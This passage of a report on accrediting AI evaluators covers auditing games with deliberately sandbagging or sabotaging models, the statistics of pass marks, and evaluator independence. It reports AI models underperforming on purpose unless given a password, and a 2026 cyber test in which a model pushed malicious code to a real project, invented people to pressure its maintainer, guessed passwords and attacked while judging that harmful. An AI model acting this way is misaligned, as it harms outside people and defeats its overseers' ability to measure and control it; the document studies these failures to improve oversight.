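Other tools helped less or made the agent worse. When the agent could read summaries of an automated behaviour test, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It relied on the summaries and explored less, so it found one behaviour, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 of 64 without them. Agents that had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool did not use it in two-thirds of their attempts. An assessor who checked only which tools an evaluator had would learn little about how well it could audit.

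### Including models with nothing wrong

A fair test of evaluators must include clean models, because an evaluator who accuses every model will catch every flawed one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game designed this way. One team, from a group that included staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, trained five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, meaning that they concealed what they could do. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors.

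The auditors spent 160 person-hours and judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they judged two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The auditors were better at recovering hidden abilities than at detecting which models were hiding them. After further training on a single correct example from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some harmless models also improved, which made it hard to tell the two groups apart. An evaluator who only has to report what a model can do may not need to make that distinction, so an accreditation body should test recovery and detection separately.

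Proficiency tests of capability lack a known answer, and models like these could also supply one. The sandbagging models scored lower unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the rules required a gap of at least ten percentage points between the two conditions on at least one test. A provider that knows the password can measure what the model can do and use that as the assigned value. Laboratories would get credit for coming close to that value, regardless of how much their results differed from one another.

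Anthropic ran a similar game to test its own audit procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who has a similar role in the company's real audits, helped by an automated agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours, a result that tossing a coin for each model would produce one time in 32.

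On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of the roughly 2,100 transcripts it produced showed the other two committing sabotage or saying they intended to, but this evidence did not show up in its averages or overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A provider that tested only an evaluator's software would have missed this reading, which was the most important part of the work here. The test was easy, however, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

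### Setting the pass mark

Suppose an evaluator has to find at least eight of ten planted flaws. If it finds each flaw with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The table compares this test with two others.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Pass mark 8 of 10 | Pass mark 7 of 10 | Pass mark 26 of 40 |
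|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 88% | 99% |

The first test, which requires finding eight of ten flaws, keeps out most weak evaluators but also fails nearly a third of the good ones. An evaluator that matched AuditBench's best agent, with a 58% chance of finding each flaw, would pass about 14% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to seven lets many more good evaluators pass, but also three times as many weak ones. Allowing resits has a similar effect. An evaluator with a 50% chance of finding each flaw has about a 16% chance of passing the first test at least once in three tries.

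A longer test can be fair to good evaluators and strict with weak ones, but it takes a lot of labor. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, forty models would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person. An accreditation body could spread the test over several years and combine the results, but the evaluator's staff and methods would change in the meantime.

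The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent, which they may not be. In AuditBench, the best tool found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when the researchers had planted it with descriptive documents, but helped much less when they had planted it in other ways. If a provider planted all ten flaws in the same way, an evaluator with the right tool might find nearly all of them, and an evaluator without it might find hardly any. In the extreme case, where an evaluator finds either all ten flaws or none, testing with ten is no better than testing with one, and the weak evaluator passes half the time. Providers therefore need to vary how they plant flaws as well as which flaws they plant.

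The test also needs a pass mark for clean models. An evaluator who wrongly accuses one clean model in five has only a 33% chance of assessing five clean models without a false accusation. A rule that allowed no false accusations would fail most such evaluators and discourage evaluators from reporting real doubts. Taylor and colleagues let their auditors express suspicion without making an accusation by having them state the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the auditors had to give a probability of 90% or more for every sandbagging model and 50% or less for every harmless one, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

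### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can often read, while a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues think that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that start doing it by accident, because the trained models don't have to reason about it in writing first.

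The training method can also damage a model in ways that make a planted flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. One model had learned to answer with a single word, so it gave no reasons when auditors asked it to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to retrain 80 such models to follow the same rules, and the new models kept more of their ability to converse.

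In a second collection of 19 models, a simple technique for reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). But some training methods left traces in that activity that revealed the flaw. An evaluator's score on planted flaws is therefore a poor estimate of the share of natural flaws it would find. The score is more useful for comparing evaluators that have taken the same test. A provider should at least check that its test models still converse and reason like the originals.

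### Keeping the test secret

Sheshadri and colleagues published their 56 models with the training data. Evaluators can practise on these models, but they are useless for an examination because anyone can look up the answers. A provider would need new flaws for every round and would have to keep them secret in a field where many experts know one another. It would also have to keep them away from the evaluators' AI tools, because a model trained on a published list of flaws may guess from the list instead of investigating.

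A laboratory that knows it is being tested can assign its best engineer and give her an extra week. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, mixing simulated cases into routine work so that staff do not know which cases are tests. For AI evaluators, this would require a developer's help. The developer could present a doctored model as its next release, and the accreditation agreement could warn evaluators that this may happen. The same method would work for a compliance auditor, with an approval removed from the company's records or a false date added.

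### The newest models

Frontier models matter most, but they are the hardest to use in a proficiency test. AuditBench's main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. An evaluator who finds flaws in it has shown skill at investigation but may still struggle with a model that notices tests more easily or performs best with different tools.

Planting a flaw in a frontier model requires training it, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic could run its sabotage game on a version of Claude because it owns Claude. If developers supplied the test models for accreditation, they would help set the test for their own evaluators. An accreditation body could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the flaws itself and having its staff watch the training, but it would still depend on the developer to keep the flaws secret.

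When a frontier model has nothing planted in it, nobody knows the right answer at the time the evaluator reports. An accreditation body could instead record the evaluator's estimate of the most that the model can do, then compare it a year later with the best result anyone has obtained from the same model. For example, suppose an evaluator had relied on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and declared that no setup would get GPT-5.6 Sol past 20% on the public games. That estimate would have been proved wrong within weeks, when OpenAI changed the settings. The accreditation body would have to exclude gains from tools that did not exist when the evaluator did the work, and it would need continued access to the model.

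## What evaluators' reports show about their competence

An accreditation body can examine an evaluator's results before anyone sets up proficiency tests, because evaluators publish reports on real frontier models. An assessor can read these with little effort before visiting anyone. The reports are weaker evidence than a good score on planted flaws, because nobody knows the right answer for a real model and the evaluator chose what to publish. Still, a reader who knows where to look can learn a lot from them about how the evaluator works.

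### Eight things to look for

Suppose the imaginary laboratory publishes a report on a new model, with a headline success rate of 62% on its forty networks. An assessor could check the report for these things:

| What to look for | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The claim tested | "The model can take a named file from a simulated network without human help" | A verdict on "cyber risk" in general |
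| Elicitation effort | Every set-up the staff tried, with its score | One set-up, with no reason for choosing it |
| Baselines | Results of human testers or an older model on the same networks | A percentage with nothing to compare it with |
| Uncertainty | The number of attempts, an interval, and an estimate of what better tools might add | "The model cannot do this" after ten failures |
| Review of transcripts | How many transcripts staff read, and how they chose them | Automatic scores that nobody checked |
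| Access and time | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the days allowed, and what the developer refused | "We had early access" |
| What was left out | Abandoned tests, and a reason for each redaction | Only tests that worked |
| Later corrections | A dated note of the error and the conclusions it changed | Years of reports without a single correction |

A weak evaluator can copy much of this, for example by reporting an uncertainty interval or adding a paragraph on elicitation. Disclosures of omissions and corrections are harder to imitate, because an evaluator has to know its own work well to explain what it left out or got wrong.

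### The July 2026 cyber test

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was comparing a new simulated network for hacking tests with an older one. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had no part in the test, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

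| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine runs in 43, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. An assessor should therefore be wary of any precise rate from this test, even one reported with an interval.

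To measure what a capable attacker could get from the model, the institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the model did not need to escape from anything. The institute had accepted the risk of this setup with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff knew how to isolate a computer and already used finer network controls in their other evaluations, but their judgement of how much isolation this test needed had gone out of date.

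Monitoring was weak too. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but it was only on 28 July that general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

The test also had a design fault. In some runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, so the model could succeed only by breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The institute also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the fault does not excuse the model. But a model that obeyed the faulty instructions would fail whatever its ability, so the fault damaged the capability measurement as well as the containment.

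In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely. In October it published its study of the model's conduct, which, according to XenoSpectrum, found that the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs. The institute had written in August that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. Both statements could be true, because an agent can guess at a password on its own machine without trying to leave it. An assessor who had read both accounts would still want to ask about the password guessing.

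The incident was not unusual. Willison introduced the news with the words "It happened again." Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the incident Willison reported, the evaluator had left internet access on by choice, but people outside the test bore the risk in every case.

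An accreditation body should therefore treat containment as part of an evaluator's competence, alongside elicitation and statistics, because an evaluator can measure hacking ability perfectly and still let the model attack strangers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets a suitable requirement that the test environment prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An assessor could ask who approved internet access for the latest model, when they last reconsidered it, and who can stop a run in progress. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

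### When the model knows it is in a test

Better containment can make a test less realistic. After the incident, the institute ran a new test in which language models simulated everything outside the tested model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested this way before its release, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

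OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised scope had given the opposite result, with GPT-6 Astra behaving far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's result would have thought the new model much safer than the old one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the institute's analysis of the July incident further. They wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The experiment had four steps:

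1. Stop the record of the July run just before the model submits the malicious code, and replace the record with a summary, as software for long tasks routinely does.
2. Add up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer is a real person outside the test and that the internet is real.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to everything it does.
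4. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would be within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

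The study does well on most of the eight items. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a specific explanation and varied the evidence systematically. They also reported a result that weakens their own finding. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between words and actions. They pointed out that a user would normally put a limit on scope in the instructions rather than in a summary. They also disclosed that they picked some quotations for clarity, from a small random set that a classifier had flagged.

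Their work also shows why it matters how an evaluator reads transcripts. When models attacked, their private reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded without good grounds that the maintainer must be simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers have such files. A reviewer who read the reasoning without checking it against the model's actions and the evidence could have accepted this excuse. Anthropic had already found that its own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

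The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident in any conclusion. A less careful evaluator might have reported its score with the others, and most readers would have accepted it. An accreditation body should give an evaluator credit for leaving the model out, provided the evaluator explains how it measured the model's awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues did include GPT-6 Astra in a larger test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, where they measured awareness alongside behaviour.

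Awareness of being tested also makes improvement hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack, but it also showed more signs of suspecting a test of its alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped newer models, while the institute cannot rule out that awareness of being watched made them careful. In 2025, Apollo Research raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might partly reflect awareness of being tested.

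An evaluator can draw a firmer conclusion from bad behaviour than from restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because in July Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them. An assessor should check that the evaluator's report does not treat bad behaviour and restraint as equally strong evidence.

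### Two methods, two answers

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

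The gap had opened within weeks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two companies' previous models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. According to the article, benchmarks can mislead because they tend to compare models with older models rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning a research project, require a model to gather context and use tools, and nobody can mark them with an answer key.

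A single index also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led overall, 166 to 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would have picked the weaker one for that work.

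Hand grading is slow, so it covers few tasks, and graders may disagree or favour a style they recognise. The choice of tasks matters as much as the grading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist partners. The firm chose 11 fields where it expects frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although SemiAnalysis judged it poor at software engineering.

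None of these rankings proves that Epoch or SemiAnalysis is incompetent, because they measured different things. An assessor learns more by comparing the method with the conclusion. If the imaginary laboratory reported that two models were equally dangerous because they had tied on an automatically graded hacking benchmark, the assessor should ask whether anyone had examined the models' work on a realistic attack. The tie could hide a 17-point gap. Epoch's result doesn't show how large such a gap would be for hacking, but it is a good reason to require at least some expert grading when the claim concerns real work.

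### Weak skill or weak access?

A shallow report may be the developer's fault. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels in January 2026:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the output, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Little, such as a list of safety measures | Minor updates and low-risk models |
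| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model on their own data | More, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal states, and set their own training objective | Nearly everything relevant, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

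Each restriction on access can hide a capability. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning hidden, an engineer will find it harder to tell whether the model refused a task or failed at it. Limits on the number of queries may leave too few attempts for a reliable result. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which training recovered every sandbagging model's hidden ability, but an evaluator who cannot train the model cannot use that method.

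What an evaluator can report also depends on how much time it has. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat a run that went wrong. Apollo's doubts about the model's low deception rates are therefore poor evidence about Apollo's skill, because it had little time to resolve them. By contrast, Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access, interviews with staff and eight weeks to investigate the four incidents in its partner's tests.

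Developers can partly make up for an evaluator's limited access by giving it information. In 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This would help METR notice a large error, but METR had to rely on the company's statement. Even a well-equipped evaluator cannot answer some questions. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full reasoning of every model they analysed, but they could not determine why training had made Mythos 5 act against its own stated judgement, which would have required detailed information about the training.

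A report may also be missing for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's competence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute's staff were able to test the model later, in their follow-up to the July incident.

An assessor can separate an evaluator's skill from the access it was given in several ways. She can read its correspondence with the developer to see whether it requested what it needed. She can check whether its conclusions stay within what its access could support. For example, an evaluator that had three days with a model and its safeguards on should not draw conclusions about the most the model could do. She can also read the evaluator's work on a model that anyone can download, because the developer's restrictions can't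 explain a shallow test there.

Weak access can itself be a result of weak competence. Developers hesitate to open their most valuable models to an organisation that might leak them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their work drew on 39 experts and three workshops, and Google supported it. They match six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, with seven kinds of risk:

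- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone else;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended.

For each risk, the RUSI report proposes technical, procedural or contractual protections and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. An accreditation body could check the protections assigned to the evaluator, for example by confirming that staff lose access on the last day of a project. Developers would then have less reason to refuse deeper access on security grounds to an evaluator that had passed.

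The RUSI report came out in May 2026, two months before the institute's cyber test went wrong. Its list mostly covers what people might do to a model or with it. In July nobody stole or leaked anything, and the harm would have come from the model's own actions. An evaluator could satisfy every item on the list and still fail at containment, so an accreditation body needs to examine containment as well as the items on the list.

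### What a polished report can hide

Any evaluator can now produce good prose by having a model write up its results. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An accreditation body that used a model to screen reports might therefore favour those written by a model.

Redaction makes even an honest report harder to check. For the follow-up to the July incident, only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts on which the results are based. The public sees short excerpts with the names removed. There were good reasons to restrict access, since the transcripts concern real people and real attacks, but readers cannot check whether an excerpt is typical. An assessor bound by confidentiality could check this by classifying a random sample of transcripts before seeing the evaluator's classifications. The institute has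 taken a step in this direction by giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Selective publication is harder to detect, because nothing in a published report reveals what is missing. Suppose an evaluator completes ten projects, five of them badly, and publishes only the five good ones. An assessor who reads everything on its website will find no fault. If she instead gets a list of all ten and picks three at random, the chance that all three are good is

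$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{4}{9}\times\frac{3}{8}=\frac{1}{12}\approx 8\%.$$

She would probably find at least one bad project, and she would learn more from three files than from the whole website. This works only if the list is complete, so she should compare it with the evaluator's invoices or contracts. She should also ask why each unpublished report was withheld, because a developer may have blocked it, which would reflect on the evaluator's independence rather than its skill.

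Corrections deserve the same attention. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like those in its partner's tests, and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic's account shows that the first search was inadequate and that the company was willing to say so. An assessor would still need to consider whether a Claude model can reliably do the final check on other Claude models.

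iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the British institute also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that staff might have missed. If an accreditation body punished every admitted error, evaluators would soon stop looking for them. It would do better to ask how the evaluator found the error, and then check at the next visit that the evaluator had made the promised change. For the institute, that would mean picking a recent cyber test and asking to see the written justification for the test's internet access.

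## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

A capable evaluator can still write a report that is too favorable to its client. Suppose the imaginary laboratory earns half its income from one developer, whose new model has failed nine attempts in ten on a test network. An engineer suspects that a tool was broken and wants two more weeks to find out. Her manager knows that the developer hopes to release the model on Friday and decides that the tool was probably fine. Nobody has lied, and the manager could defend the decision to an assessor, but he might have given her the two weeks if the laboratory's income hadn't depended on this developer.

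A proficiency test would not reveal this problem, because the laboratory has no client to please when it takes one. Independence therefore needs its own rules. A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing it, paying it, sharing ownership with it, giving it other business, exchanging staff with it, controlling its access or publications, or befriending its staff.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

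Developers mostly choose their own evaluators, so they can look for a lenient one. If a testing laboratory has five clients that pay equally and one leaves because it is too strict, the laboratory loses a fifth of its income, and the other four may notice why. Having somebody else assign the evaluator would fix this, but the assigned evaluator may lack the right specialist, and the developer has to open an unreleased model to an organisation it did not pick.

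The usual rule on payment forbids fees that depend on the result. This rule has almost no drawbacks, but it achieves little by itself because a developer can still reward a favorable report with next year's contract.

METR refuses payment altogether. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research and accepted only free tokens (use of the company's models), mostly for data analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash because they are the main thing AI companies sell. The objection has some force, but METR has also received tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company controls the supply.

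An evaluator that refuses fees depends on donors. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Gyges points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that was funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. Whatever the donors intended, an accreditation body that asks an evaluator for a list of its clients should also ask for a list of its donors and what they own.

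### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on choice and payment comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factories used to hire and pay the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 factories, they randomly moved 233 to the new system, which made four changes:

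- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurement.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not. Emissions from the factories they audited also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made most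 of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. An accreditation body that examined only those firms' staff and methods could not have told their honest reports from their false ones, because the difference was in who had hired and paid the firms.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It gives little reason to expect that a ban on result-dependent fees would work on its own.

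### Applying the results to a small market

Frontier AI has a handful of large developers and, for some risks, only a few qualified evaluators. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers can still work on this scale. Its main purpose is to keep an evaluator's report this year from affecting whether it gets a contract next year, and a draw among four evaluators does that as well as a draw among forty. But if two of the four have conflicts of interest and a third lacks the biologist a test requires, only one is left to choose. The evaluators also depend on the same few companies for all their work, so they may hesitate to anger the industry as a whole.

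Rechecks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Technicians can return to a chimney the following week and compare the new reading with a legal limit, but a second AI laboratory might get a different score for legitimate reasons, as the government institutes did in their joint exercises. Spot checks also deter less when there are few audits. If an oversight body rechecks one audit in five at random, an evaluator that does one audit a year has a $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ chance of going three years without a recheck. The body would do better to recheck part of every audit, such as a random tenth of the transcripts and every attempt that the evaluator excluded. In the opening example, it would then see the nine failures and the engineer's doubts about the tool.

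Honest reports probably changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. In AI the penalties may be too small to have the same effect. Under the Illinois act, the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the audit duty begins. Bad publicity might cost a developer more than the fine, but only if the public can read the report.

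### Shares, other business and jobs

A researcher who owns shares in a developer may lose money if her report delays a release. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. That rule would still let someone with a large holding in Anthropic profit from a damning report on OpenAI. A ban on shares in any frontier developer would prevent this, but it would be expensive for former employees, who may hold shares they can't easily sell or would have to sell long before they wanted to.

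Other business has a similar effect on whole firms. Accenture, one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI models, including Anthropic's. Its evaluations may be excellent, but their readers would want to know how much the other work is worth. Banning other business altogether would exclude many of the big consulting and accounting firms, which are among the few organisations that could quickly supply many auditors.

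California's AB 1405, a 2026 law that sets up a state register of AI auditors, has a narrower rule. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate a system, process or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. But the law also requires them to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each problem they find. If the developer adopts those measures, the same auditor may return a year later to judge how well they worked. International accreditation rules prevent this by forbidding assessors to recommend specific solutions.

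An auditor may go easy on former colleagues, or on a company she hopes will hire her. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but CalMatters shows that the legislature dropped this restriction. The final law bans individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after she finishes.

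The legislature also narrowed a 12-month ban on auditing a former employer. The final version applies only to people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or a material part in it, while working at the company. Someone who worked on Anthropic's billing software until last month could therefore help audit its safety procedures.

Under the longer ban, an auditor who assessed every large developer once a year could not have joined any of them without first leaving auditing for up to a year. Many young researchers would have refused to become auditors on those terms. But the final rule does little about an auditor who hopes for a job with a developer and is willing to wait until the report is out.

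### Access and publication

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's questions can answer them slowly, offer a restricted version of the model or end the arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, tries to prevent this. Its more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want embedded evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.

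Each of these protections carries a risk. Anyone given privileged access could leak a company's secrets, and a funder who promises money regardless of the findings may support an evaluator that does poor work. Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and would benefit from the terms they propose. The terms may still be sound, because the people who do this work are also the most likely to know how a developer can obstruct it.

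METR's study of Anthropic shows how a company can control what an evaluator publishes. Bot Mutiny reports the study's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let the evaluator share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redacted information could have sped up other AI developers.

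METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But the public cannot check the conclusions METR drew from the hidden evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

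The open letter would not have prevented these redactions. Its signatories accept a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests, including intellectual property, and Anthropic could have argued that its training methods qualified. Publishing everything might also have helped rival companies speed up, when embedding evaluators was partly meant to help the industry slow down. An accreditation body could reduce this conflict by sending someone, bound by confidentiality, to read a sample of the redacted passages and report whether the company's reasons for removing them were true.

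### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Friendship between evaluators and company staff is the hardest influence to regulate, and it is more likely when evaluators work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment.

Amodei's case for embedded evaluators starts from the weakness of self-reporting. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his September essay as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator can look for what the company left out. Amodei's terms give the evaluator the access to do this and let Anthropic redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not unfavorable findings.

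Chiodo told Krywko that this view of what auditors need was "extremely naive", because auditors who get a badge and a desk go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and soon find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrust the company's right to redact. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves that right in its first proposal has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects companies to redact for commercial and political reasons rather than technical ones.

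Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. An auditor therefore has to spend a lot of time with the staff without becoming one of them.

Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because they work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

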